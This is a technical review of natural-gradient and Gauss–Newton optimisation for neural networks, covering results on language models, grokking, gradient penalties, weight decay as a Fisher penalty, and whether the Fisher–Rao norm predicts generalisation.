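But SGD training was also lazy by both measures, and it reached a lower training loss than Gauss–Newton in the long run. Laziness therefore can't explain why Gauss–Newton did worse than SGD, though it may explain why both did worse than Adam. Under SGD the weights barely moved, as expected in lazy training, whereas under Gauss–Newton they moved about as far as under Adam without producing new representations.

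Gauss–Newton training is not always lazy. In *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models*, Arbel, Menegaux and Wolinski (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer of 5,000 units to imitate a network with 5 units, using all 500 training examples in every step. With large starting weights, Gauss–Newton and gradient descent both did no better than a network whose hidden layer stayed random. With small starting weights, both learned useful features and outperformed that network. Larger steps improved the features gradient descent learned but worsened those Gauss–Newton learned, so Gauss–Newton had to train slowly to generalise well.

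Buffelli and colleagues tried both remedies on their deeper networks. Smaller steps didn't help, larger starting weights worked better than small ones, and every variant did worse than Adam. They also trained with Adam for 50 passes and then switched to Gauss–Newton, which stalled even from this better starting point. When they started with Gauss–Newton and switched to Adam, Adam reached a lower loss than Gauss–Newton had.

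### Language models: 54 steps against 292

*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result with language models of 45 and 150 million weights. It uses the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, including H, so the metric here is the Fisher metric.

At each step, their method replaces the network with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one, and minimises this simpler problem with an ordinary optimiser, Muon, without building the matrix. A line search then sets how much of the proposed change to apply, which they found essential for stable training. All runs, including those of the rival methods, started from a model already trained briefly with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

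The target was a validation loss of 3.25 on C4, a large collection of web text. At that loss the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 1 in 26. Each method used batches so large that larger ones would hardly reduce the number of steps. SOAP, the strongest existing method in the comparison, runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system that it estimates separately for each layer. The last column is the product of the two before it.

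| Method (150 million weights) | Tokens per step | Steps to reach 3.25 | Tokens in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Gauss–Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layer-by-layer Gauss–Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | 35 billion |

The layer-by-layer version ignores interactions between layers, as K-FAC often does, and performed only slightly worse as a result. SOAP also works layer by layer, so the gap between 78 and 292 steps suggests that current methods approximate each layer's curvature poorly. Another variant, which kept the exact loss and linearised only the network, performed about the same, so the quadratic approximation to the loss did little harm.

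Each outer step took about 1,800 inner updates, because Muon processed the 240 million tokens in pieces of about 130,000. Training was about 1.5 times slower than with a standard optimiser. Abreu and colleagues present the method as a way to measure what better optimisers could achieve, not as one for practical use.

The advantage also depends on the batch size. In a second experiment, every run had the same budget of 3 billion tokens. Gauss–Newton and SOAP performed similarly with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss–Newton was better with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss–Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW with batches of 1.2 million tokens reached 3.4, slightly better than Gauss–Newton with the largest batches. The benefit of Gauss–Newton with very large batches is that it needs fewer sequential steps, which matters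 to a lab that can spread each batch over many processors.

### A shorter delay and a lower ceiling

Some networks fit their training data early and start to generalise only much later, which is called grokking. One theory is that such a network spends a long time in the lazy regime before it begins to learn features. If so, a method that gets through the lazy regime faster should shorten the delay. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*.

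In the lazy regime with squared error, as in the linear models of the previous section, gradient descent learns some directions much faster than others, while undamped Gauss–Newton learns them all at the same rate. With damping μ, the Gauss–Newton rate for each direction is λ/(μ + λ), where λ is its eigenvalue in the neural tangent kernel. For eigenvalues of 10 and 0.01, the rates differ by a factor of 1,000 under gradient descent and about 11 under Gauss–Newton with μ = 0.1.

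The delay did become shorter in several tasks. In one, Jiang and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 23 and made it lazier by scaling up its output. The delay grew with the scaling under SGD but stayed short under damped Gauss–Newton.

The most demanding test was a standard grokking task, addition modulo 97, with a transformer of about 400,000 weights. The network trained on half of all possible sums, in batches of 512, using the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix with damping. Validation accuracy rose earlier than with Adam but levelled off at about 45%, while Adam reached nearly 100%. Chance is about 1%, so the network had learned part of the rule. The task amounts to filling in the missing entries of a 97 × 97 table, which makes it similar to the matrix-completion problem of the previous section, where the natural gradient left the missing entries unchanged.

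Starting with Gauss–Newton and finishing with another optimiser gave different results on different tasks. On 1,000 MNIST digits with a squared-error loss, 2,000 steps of damped Gauss–Newton followed by 20,000 steps of AdamW gave the short delay and recovered AdamW's final accuracy. On addition modulo 97, Jiang and colleagues switched to Adam after 3,000 steps. The network eventually generalised fully, but the validation loss spiked on the way, and the switch saved no time because Adam needed about as many steps as from a fresh start. Gauss–Newton had apparently led the network to a solution far from one that generalises.

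In the MNIST runs, damped Gauss–Newton reached a lower loss than AdamW but classified fewer digits correctly, so comparing optimisers by loss alone can be misleading.

### Adding a gradient penalty

If a pure natural gradient fits too aggressively, a penalty might restrain it. *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (Dash, Abdi and colleagues, 2026) combines K-FAC with a penalty on the size of the gradient. Other researchers have linked this penalty to better generalisation under plain gradient descent.

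In the derivation, the penalty damps the Fisher matrix by adding a multiple of the identity proportional to the squared length of the average gradient, so the damping weakens as the gradient shrinks. Taken literally, the added term is always zero, because the derivation averages the gradient over labels drawn from the model, and that average vanishes. (For a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads, the average is 0.9 × 1/0.9 − 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 0.) The algorithms differ from the derivation. One, RING, damps each of K-FAC's two matrices in proportion to that matrix's size. Another, RENG, uses a fixed amount of damping and also adds the size of the loss gradient to the training objective.

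Dash and colleagues tested these methods on networks that other groups had trained. They adapted the networks to new tasks with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The table gives the test scores of the language model RoBERTa on eight tasks, averaged over five runs. The scores are accuracies in percent, except for CoLA and STS-B, where they are correlations multiplied by 100. Dash and colleagues count the first four tasks as having plenty of data.

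| Task | AdamW | K-FAC | K-FAC with RING | K-FAC with RENG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 85.5 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| QQP | 87.2 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| QNLI | 90.0 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| CoLA | 62.0 | 56.2 | 58.5 | 62.2 |
| STS-B | 88.8 | 81.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| MRPC | 87.8 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| RTE | 71.8 | 71.0 | 76.5 | 75.2 |

Without a gradient penalty, K-FAC beat AdamW on the four large tasks and lost on the four small ones. RING improved on K-FAC on all eight, and RENG beat AdamW on all eight.

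On images, by contrast, K-FAC alone beat AdamW on all five datasets and scored highest of any method on CIFAR-100 (89.3%) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (93.1%), a set of cat and dog photographs. RING improved on K-FAC only on CIFAR-10, and RENG did so on only two of the five datasets. The claim in Dash and colleagues' abstract that the new methods consistently improve generalisation is therefore too strong.

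Some of the scores are also hard to believe. AdamW scored only slightly higher on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred (88.9% and 87.8%), which suggests a badly tuned baseline. On MNLI the gap between AdamW and K-FAC is 11.7 points, far more than on any other large task. The best damping was 10⁻⁶ for plain K-FAC but 10⁻⁴ for RING and RENG, so part of the improvement may come from damping alone. The most useful finding is the split between large and small tasks, because it appears under identical methods and has a plausible cause.

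### What may reconcile the results

The experiments differ in many ways at once, so what follows is inference, apart from the few comparisons that one study made internally.

Batch size has the best support. A Fisher matrix computed from a batch is a very poor estimate of the population Fisher when the batch has far fewer examples than the network has weights. It assigns zero length to most directions, so it can't prevent updates from damaging what the network has learned about other inputs. The table compares the number of weights with the number of examples in each step.

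| Run | Weights | Examples per step | Weights per example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible network, CIFAR-10 | 147 million | 1,024 images | 144,000 | Stalled |
| Transformer, addition modulo 97 | 0.4 million | 512 sums | 780 | 45% validation accuracy |
| Language model | 150 million | 4 million tokens | 38 | About level with SOAP |
| Language model | 150 million | 240 million tokens | 0.6 | 54 steps against 292 |

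The last two rows come from the same study, so comparing them measures the effect of batch size. Buffelli and colleagues made a similar comparison within their own study. With 1,024 images per step, Gauss–Newton was fast when those images were the whole training set, but stalled when they were one of about 50 batches from CIFAR-10.

The ranking of simpler optimisers can also depend on batch size. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) compared Adam with SGD on language, images, genomes and molecules, with the amount of training data held fixed. In most settings SGD reached the lower training loss with small batches and Adam with large ones. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the architecture, and in a few settings one method did better at every batch size tested. The study didn't include the natural gradient,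 which Adam resembles only loosely, but it is a good reason to distrust any ranking of optimisers at a single batch size, including the one at 1,024 images.

The experiments also differ in how often the network trains on the same data. The language models probably saw each piece of text about once, since C4 contains much more text than any of the runs used. Every batch is new to the model, so training loss and validation loss measure nearly the same thing, and a method that optimises faster also scores better on validation. The arithmetic network went through its roughly 4,700 training sums hundreds of times. Any good optimiser can fit this set exactly, and its validation score depends on which exact fit it finds.

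Zhang and colleagues tested how repeating the training data affects Adam and SGD. They trained a 50-million-weight language model with Adam and, at several points, continued from the same weights with each method. With 80 passes over 10 million tokens, both methods brought the training loss close to zero, although SGD took longer. With one pass over a billion tokens, SGD never caught up. Speed therefore matters most in single-pass training, which is where Gauss–Newton did best. The 54-step result shows that Gauss–Newton optimises quickly, but not that it generalises better than another method at the same training loss.

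Repetition could also explain Dash and colleagues' results on language tasks, since models overfit small datasets more easily. It doesn't explain the results for reversible networks, which stalled before they had fitted their training data.

Damping is the third candidate. Abreu and colleagues didn't solve their quadratic problem exactly, and an incomplete solution acts much like damping. If the inner optimiser were plain gradient descent with 20 steps of size 0.1, it would cover 88% of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature 1, but only 2% in a direction with curvature 0.01. It would therefore barely move in the unreliable, nearly flat directions. In the reversible networks, by contrast, the step solved for the full output change except for the smallest singular values. Buffelli and colleagues damped only the matrix of each layer's inputs, because their construction doesn't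 easily allow damping of the whole step, and this may have been the wrong kind of damping. In the experiment described in the previous section, Wadia and colleagues found that moderate damping of the whole matrix let Gauss–Newton beat gradient descent on test loss.

Damping isn't sufficient, however, because the transformer that stuck at 45% had it too. Jiang and colleagues lowered the damping from 1 to 0.1 over the first 200 steps and report no other schedule for that task, so stronger damping might have raised the ceiling or brought back the delay. Choosing between these explanations would require training a single network with the Fisher metric at several levels of damping, while also varying the batch size and the number of passes through the data.

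## Weight decay: when it acts as a Fisher penalty

Weight decay is the most common explicit regulariser in deep learning. At every training step it multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below 1. The penalty this imposes depends on the optimiser, and under the natural gradient it is approximately a Fisher penalty rather than the plain Euclidean penalty it resembles.

### Two ways to shrink the weights

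An L2 penalty adds ½λ|θ|² to the loss, and the gradient of that term is λθ. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, this multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the L2 penalty and weight decay are the same. They differ once the optimiser multiplies the gradient by C⁻¹, the inverse of some matrix C, because the L2 term is part of the gradient and decay is not:

L2 penalty: θ ← (I − ηλC⁻¹)θ − ηC⁻¹∇L

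weight decay: θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηC⁻¹∇L

The L2 penalty shrinks the weights least in directions where C is large, while decay shrinks them all equally. Taking C⁻¹ out as a common factor turns the decay update into

θ ← θ − ηC⁻¹(∇L + λCθ)

If C is constant, λCθ is the gradient of ½λθᵀCθ, so weight decay penalises the size of the weights as measured by C. Grosse (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay*, calls this derivation only approximate because C usually changes. When C is the Fisher matrix, the penalty is λ times the local approximation to the KL divergence between the model and a reference model with all weights at zero. For a classifier with no biases (constant terms), this reference model gives every class the same probability.

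Suppose a linear model has two weights, its Fisher matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and both weights equal 1 at the best fit to the data. The table shows how the natural gradient behaves with λ = 1 and η = 0.1.

| Method | Shrinkage per step, first weight | Shrinkage per step, second weight | Final weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 penalty | 2.5% | 10% | 0.8 and 0.5 |
| Weight decay | 10% | 10% | 0.5 and 0.5 |

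The L2 penalty shrinks the second weight more because the data constrain it less. Weight decay halves the model's output on every input. The Fisher matrix of a linear model is constant, so the Fisher interpretation is exact here.

### Where the Fisher interpretation fails

In a classifier, the Fisher matrix changes with the weights. For the logistic unit described earlier, with log-odds z, the Fisher penalty is ½z²p(1 − p), with a fair coin (z = 0) as the reference.

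| Probability p | Half the squared Fisher–Rao distance from the even coin | ½z²p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 1.14 | 0.02 |

The quadratic matches the distance near the reference, but it peaks at p = 0.92 and then falls, because the Fisher information shrinks faster than z² grows. Minimising it would make a model past that peak even more confident. Weight decay treats the matrix as fixed, so it always pulls z towards 0. This makes it a more sensible regulariser than the quadratic it approximately follows, but its strength doesn't match the true distance either.

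The interpretation works better for the plain Gauss–Newton matrix G, which leaves out the loss's second derivatives. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) study networks without biases that use ReLU units, which replace negative signals with zero. They prove that for these networks θᵀGθ is the average squared output times the square of the number of layers, and that its true gradient is a constant multiple of Gθ. Treating G as fixed therefore changes only the gradient's scale. In the earlier model that multiplies its input by a and then by b, θᵀGθ is 4a²b² for an input of 1. It equals 4 at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), while the squared Euclidean lengths are 2 and about 100.

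Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals to mean 0 and variance 1 within each batch, removes the Fisher penalty on the weights before it. Multiplying those weights by any positive number leaves the predictions unchanged, so θᵀFθ is zero however large they are. The derivation also needs F to be invertible, which it isn't here. Adding damping ρ gives an inverse, but the penalty on these weights is then ρ|θ|², which is Euclidean.

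### A comparison on image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues compared SGD, Adam and two versions of K-FAC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One version approximates the Fisher matrix, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and the other approximates the plain Gauss–Newton matrix. They chose the learning rate and decay strength for each method using 5,000 held-out images. The table gives the percentage test accuracy of a widened ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, without and with weight decay. Augmentation means randomly flipping and cropping the training images.

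| Optimiser | Neither batch normalisation nor augmentation | Batch normalisation only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 85.47 → 86.63 | 86.13 → 90.65 | 92.95 → 95.14 |
| Adam | 84.43 → 87.54 | 89.46 → 90.61 | 93.63 → 94.66 |
| K-FAC, Fisher | 86.82 → 90.22 | 89.78 → 91.24 | 93.80 → 95.35 |
| K-FAC, Gauss–Newton | 85.24 → 90.64 | 89.94 → 90.91 | 93.44 → 95.04 |

Without batch normalisation or augmentation, weight decay added 5.4 points to Gauss–Newton K-FAC, 3.4 to Fisher K-FAC and 1.2 to SGD. The benefit is therefore not specific to the Fisher metric, although Fisher K-FAC did gain more than SGD, as one would expect if a Fisher penalty were better than a Euclidean one. With both batch normalisation and augmentation, the best Fisher K-FAC result was only 0.2 points above the best SGD result.

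Zhang and colleagues also compared weight decay with an L2 penalty under the same optimiser. Weight decay did better wherever the two differ, including with Adam and K-FAC.

### Why decay helped

With batch normalisation and SGD or Adam, decay acts mainly as a learning-rate schedule. Doubling the weights of a normalised layer leaves its function unchanged but halves its gradient. A step of a given size also turns the doubled weight vector only half as far, so each SGD step turns it about a quarter as much. The effective learning rate under SGD is therefore η/|θ|². Without decay, SGD steadily lengthens the weight vector. Grosse calculates that the effective learning rate would then fall roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, if the gradient for weights of unit length stayed constant. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs without decay, it fell tenfold in the first 50 passes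 through the data, while decay kept it nearly constant between scheduled reductions. A higher effective rate means more gradient noise, which can regularise.

Zhang and colleagues isolated this effect by training a ResNet32 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-100 without decay and, after each epoch, rescaling the weights of each normalised layer to the length they had at the same point in a run with decay. Rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged and alters only the effective learning rate, yet it closed almost all of the gap in test accuracy between training with and without decay. Adding decay to the final layer, which has no normalisation, closed the rest. A penalty on the predictions therefore can't explain the part of the benefit that rescaling recovered.

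The Fisher interpretation is most relevant to K-FAC without batch normalisation. In a linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the K-FAC version of θᵀGθ is proportional to the squared norm of the input–output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. When this Jacobian is small, small changes to an input have little effect on the output. Real networks satisfy none of these conditions, so Zhang and colleagues measured the Jacobian's squared norm directly at the end of training.

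| Network and optimiser | Without decay | With decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, SGD | 564 | 142 |
| VGG16, Gauss–Newton K-FAC | 498 | 51 |
| ResNet32, SGD | 2,765 | 1,074 |
| ResNet32, Gauss–Newton K-FAC | 2,115 | 64 |

On ResNet32, weight decay shrank the Jacobian 33-fold under K-FAC but less than threefold under SGD. Among networks that fitted every training example, those with smaller Jacobians also had smaller gaps between training and test loss. These measurements used the Gauss–Newton metric. Zhang and colleagues only suggest that the analysis may carry over to the Fisher version, where the penalty θᵀFθ is the Fisher–Rao norm. The next section examines this norm as a measure of complexity.

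With K-FAC and batch normalisation, weight decay helps by limiting the effective damping rather than by acting as a Fisher penalty on the weights. For a normalised layer, the Fisher matrix shrinks in proportion to 1/|θ|², while the damping stays fixed. If the weights grow tenfold, the damping becomes 100 times stronger relative to the matrix, and the method approaches gradient descent. Decay preserves the natural-gradient step by keeping the weights small. This matters more for the Fisher version of K-FAC than for the Gauss–Newton version, because the Fisher matrix also shrinks as predictions become confident. In one run, the first layer's Fisher matrix, computed for weights of unit length, shrank by four orders of magnitude in 50 passes, while the Gauss–Newton matrix doubled.

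### AdamW and Muon: limits on the weights

Few large models are trained with K-FAC. Later work has found that, with the optimisers used instead, decay limits the size of the weights. The simplest case is sign descent, a simplified form of Adam that moves each weight by η against the sign of its gradient. Decay shrinks the weight by ηλ|θ|. The two steps balance when |θ| = 1/λ, so no weight can stay above that size.

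The earlier algebra gives the same result. Dividing a gradient g by its size gives its sign, so C is |g|, and decay adds a pull of λ|g|θ to the gradient. This pull fades with the gradient, so a minimum inside the limit stays where it was. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10. If the loss is ½(θ − 3)², sign descent with decay ends at 3, whereas an L2 penalty of the same strength ends at 2.7. If the loss is ½(θ − 20)², decay stops the weight at 10 and the L2 penalty stops it at 18.

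Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, extend this to AdamW, proving that if it converges when each step uses the full dataset, the point it reaches satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value. The proof requires Adam's average of squared gradients to have at least as long a memory as its average of gradients. In their tests on a small language model, the largest weight stayed near or below 1/λ under several settings, but not under Adam's default ones. They doubt that weights reach 1/λ when gradients are noisy, because noise increases the denominator in Adam's update and so shortens its steps.

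Muon has a similar limit. It replaces each layer's update with a matrix whose singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors in its principal directions) are all 1. In *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, Chen, Li and Liu (2025) prove that Muon with decay minimises the loss subject to the constraint that no weight matrix has a singular value above 1/λ, although it converges to such a solution only if the gradient noise vanishes. According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), Sfyraki and Wang separately show that Muon with decay is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical algorithm for constrained optimisation. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with λ = 2, the singular values of a ResNet-18 fell below 0.5 within about 400 steps and stayed there. The limits also held in language models of up to 300 million weights.

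At ordinary strengths, these limits are probably too loose to matter much. With λ = 0.1, AdamW allows individual weights of up to 10, and most weights in a language model are far smaller. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) used λ of at most 0.2, which permits singular values of 5 or more, whereas a square weight matrix with standard random initial weights starts at about 1.4. Neither limit involves the Fisher matrix, and both depend on how the weights are scaled. The pairs (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) make identical predictions, but only the first breaks a limit of 5.

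Adam's division by the size of the gradient also helps explain why L2 penalties work badly with it. When the gradient of the loss is small, the penalty's gradient dominates, and Adam scales it up into a full-sized step towards zero. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves for a small convolutional network that the L2 penalty must be weaker with Adam than weight decay can be with AdamW. On CIFAR-10, Adam's test error rose sharply once λ exceeded 0.05, while AdamW still worked well at 0.5.

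### Why language models use weight decay

A language model that sees each piece of text about once has little chance to overfit, yet its developers usually apply weight decay. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model on web text. The gap between training and validation loss was close to zero even without decay, but decay lowered the final training loss. When they trained a model without decay and adjusted its learning rate at every step to match the effective rate of the run with decay, which for Adam is η/|θ|, the two loss curves coincided.

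The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in large training runs, the matched run without decay diverged. Decay therefore also stabilises training in a way that a learning-rate schedule alone did not. A plain L2 penalty lowered the training loss about as well as decay did, further evidence that the effect has little to do with the shape of the penalty.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed the match on a much broader range of models, with up to a billion weights. In 26 comparisons, runs with different learning rates and weight sizes but the same effective rate had losses that differed by less than 0.005 on average over training, compared with 0.011 to 0.016 when only the random seed changed. They also lowered the final loss by letting the weights grow faster late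 in training, which would not be expected if decay worked by favouring small weights.

Weight decay often raises the loss early in training and lowers it only near the end. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the higher effective learning rate, which speeds up learning but adds noise that hides the gain until the rate falls. The best decay strength also depends on the length of the run. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that strong decay speeds up short runs considerably, but that its advantage shrinks as training gets longer.

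The effective learning rate doesn't explain all of weight decay's effects. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss, since two models with the same loss curve can still behave differently afterwards. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that stronger decay during pretraining led to larger gains from later fine-tuning, so a model that was worse after pretraining could be better after fine-tuning. They also report less overfitting to the training data, which is hard to reconcile with D'Angelo and colleagues' conclusion that decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser.

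For image classifiers, D'Angelo and colleagues find that weight decay regularises indirectly. Their ResNet18 runs with the same final training loss and weight norm had different test errors, so the penalised objective can't determine generalisation. They conjecture that decay combined with a large learning rate keeps the training loss above zero, which sustains the SGD noise, and that this noise penalises the squared norm of J, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. That squared norm is the trace of the plain Gauss–Newton matrix, which for squared error equals the trace of the Fisher matrix up to scale. If the conjecture is right, decay involves Fisher geometry by making the predictions less sensitive to the weights, without pulling them towards any reference.

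### Is Euclidean decay structurally inferior?

Caraffa claims that Euclidean weight decay is structurally unable to guarantee optimal regularisation. The claim depends on decay penalising Euclidean distance, as it does under plain gradient descent. Under K-FAC without batch normalisation, the same shrinkage is close to the Fisher-type penalty that Caraffa recommends, and under AdamW and Muon it matches neither penalty.

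Caraffa's longer paper also treats decay as the erasure of information, and states that a decay of 0.05 removes 5% of each weight per step. In AdamW the fraction is ηλ, which is 0.005% at a learning rate of 0.001. Shrinking every weight by a known factor is reversible, apart from rounding, and in a layer before batch normalisation it doesn't change the predictions.

The best evidence for a weaker version of the claim is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of decay with an L2 penalty under K-FAC, because only the shape of the penalty differs. Decay did better, but it also did better under Adam, where it isn't a Fisher penalty, and in networks with batch normalisation, where the Fisher penalty on most weights is zero. A fair test would compare the two penalties in a network without normalisation, with the damping and effective learning rate matched, and none of these studies ran one. The results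 so far support choosing decay over an L2 penalty with a preconditioned optimiser, but they don't show that the Fisher metric is the reason.

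## Complexity measures: does Fisher geometry predict test error?

Weight decay under K-FAC is approximately a penalty on the Fisher–Rao norm. That penalty is useful only if networks with a small norm generalise better. Researchers have mostly tested this by treating the norm as a complexity measure. A complexity measure is a number calculated from a trained network, and perhaps its training data, that should be lower when the generalisation gap (error on new data minus error on training data) is smaller.

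### The rescaling problem

The simplest complexity measure is the sum of the squared weights. For a two-weight ReLU unit, which is the earlier model with a ReLU between its weights a and b, this sum is 2 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both settings give the same predictions.

Measures of flatness have the same problem. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The opposite is sharpness, often measured by the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). Suppose a model predicts abx and its only training example has input 1 and label 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At any exact fit the trace is a² + b², so it also goes from 2 to 100.01 when the weights change from a = b = 1 to a = 10, b = 0.1, although the predictions stay the same. Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017 and proved that rescaling can make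 the Hessian's eigenvalues arbitrarily large without changing a network's predictions.

### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, proposed the Fisher–Rao norm, a complexity measure that does not change under rescaling. Its square is θᵀFθ for a network with weights θ, where F is the Fisher matrix at θ. They interpret the norm as an approximate Fisher–Rao distance from the network with all weights at zero, though it isn't strictly a norm because it violates the triangle inequality. It matters whether the labels in F come from the model or from the training data, but they leave this open.

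The norm has a much simpler form in networks that have no biases and use ReLU or similar units. If such a network has L hidden layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output f by c^(L+1). Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ·∇f = (L + 1)f. Since θᵀFθ is the average of (θ·∇ℓ)², where ℓ is the loss on one example, the chain rule gives

θᵀFθ = (L + 1)² · E[ ⟨∂ℓ/∂f, f⟩² ]

The weights affect the right-hand side only through the outputs, so two networks of the same depth that compute the same function have the same norm.

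### What the norm measures after training

For squared loss with labels drawn from the model, the norm is L + 1 times the root-mean-square output, up to scale, as it was for the Gauss–Newton matrix in the previous section. Penalising it therefore penalises large outputs. If F uses only the training inputs, every exact fit has the same norm, because its outputs equal the training labels. A network that has memorised random ±1 labels has the same norm as one that has learned real ±1 labels. If F uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is proportional to the remaining error, so the norm is zero for every exact fit.

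For a classifier, the version with model labels fades as predictions become very confident, like the quadratic penalty in the previous section. The version with training labels fades much faster. The table applies the identity to a single two-class example, leaving out the factor (L + 1)².

| Probability given to the true label | Labels from the model | Training labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 20.7 |
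| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.0021 |
| 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.000048 |

If the two-weight unit gives every training example a probability of 0.99, increasing both weights by 22% raises the probability to 0.999 and cuts the squared norm with model labels to less than a quarter of its value. No predicted class changes, so the error rate on new data stays the same.

When the Fisher–Rao norm is computed with the training labels, it depends mainly on how the remaining loss is spread over the examples. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 on about one example in 460 and fits the rest perfectly. Its average loss is the same as that of a network that gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, but its squared norm is about 20 times as large.

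### Comparison with other norms

Liang and colleagues prove, for absolute-error loss and a single output, that the Fisher–Rao norm divided by L + 1 is never larger than suitably scaled versions of several other norms. These include the spectral norm, which is the product of the layers' largest singular values, and the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. For example, if a network subtracts the output of one hidden unit from that of an identical unit, and all its weights have absolute value 1, its output is always zero. Its Fisher–Rao norm is therefore zero, but its path norm, taken as the sum of the absolute values of those products, is 2.

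This inequality doesn't extend the other norms' guarantees to the Fisher–Rao norm. A theorem may show that networks with a small path norm generalise well, but it doesn't cover a network with a small Fisher–Rao norm and a large path norm. Liang and colleagues prove a direct guarantee only for networks without nonlinear units. Their bound on how well such networks can fit random labels is proportional to √(p/N), where p is the number of inputs and N the number of examples, and it doesn't depend on width or depth. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and 50,000 images, √(p/N) is about 0.25. For ReLU networks, their bound includes an approximation error whose size they don't calculate.

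### The first experiments

Liang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with no explicit regularisation. With two hidden layers, the Fisher–Rao norm stayed roughly constant or fell as the network widened, which is not true in general of the sum of squares and similar measures. The norm was also roughly constant across depths after dividing by L + 1, where L is the number of hidden layers. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, later proved that the average norm doesn't depend on width in very wide networks.

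Liang and colleagues then replaced some of the labels with random ones. The version with training labels tracked the generalisation gap as they varied the share of random labels and the network width. In networks trained with the natural gradient, it was 59% higher for fully random labels than for the real ones. The spectral norm was 50% higher, so it separated the two cases almost as well. The version with model labels, which uses the true Fisher matrix, was only 32% higher.

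### Thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran a much larger test. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss wouldn't predict the generalisation gap. They also trained networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and compared about 40 measures.

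The basic score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A second score, Ψ, compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings. Both are 1 for a perfect measure and about 0 for guessing.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, τ | CIFAR-10, Ψ | SVHN, τ | SVHN, Ψ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
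| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Remaining training loss | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

On CIFAR-10, the Fisher–Rao norm ranked 54% of pairs correctly. Its Ψ was about the same as that of the small differences in training loss left when training stopped. The best measure in the table is based on the largest change to the weights, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps training error below 10%. Rescaling also leaves this measure essentially unchanged, so a measure can avoid the rescaling problem without the Fisher matrix.

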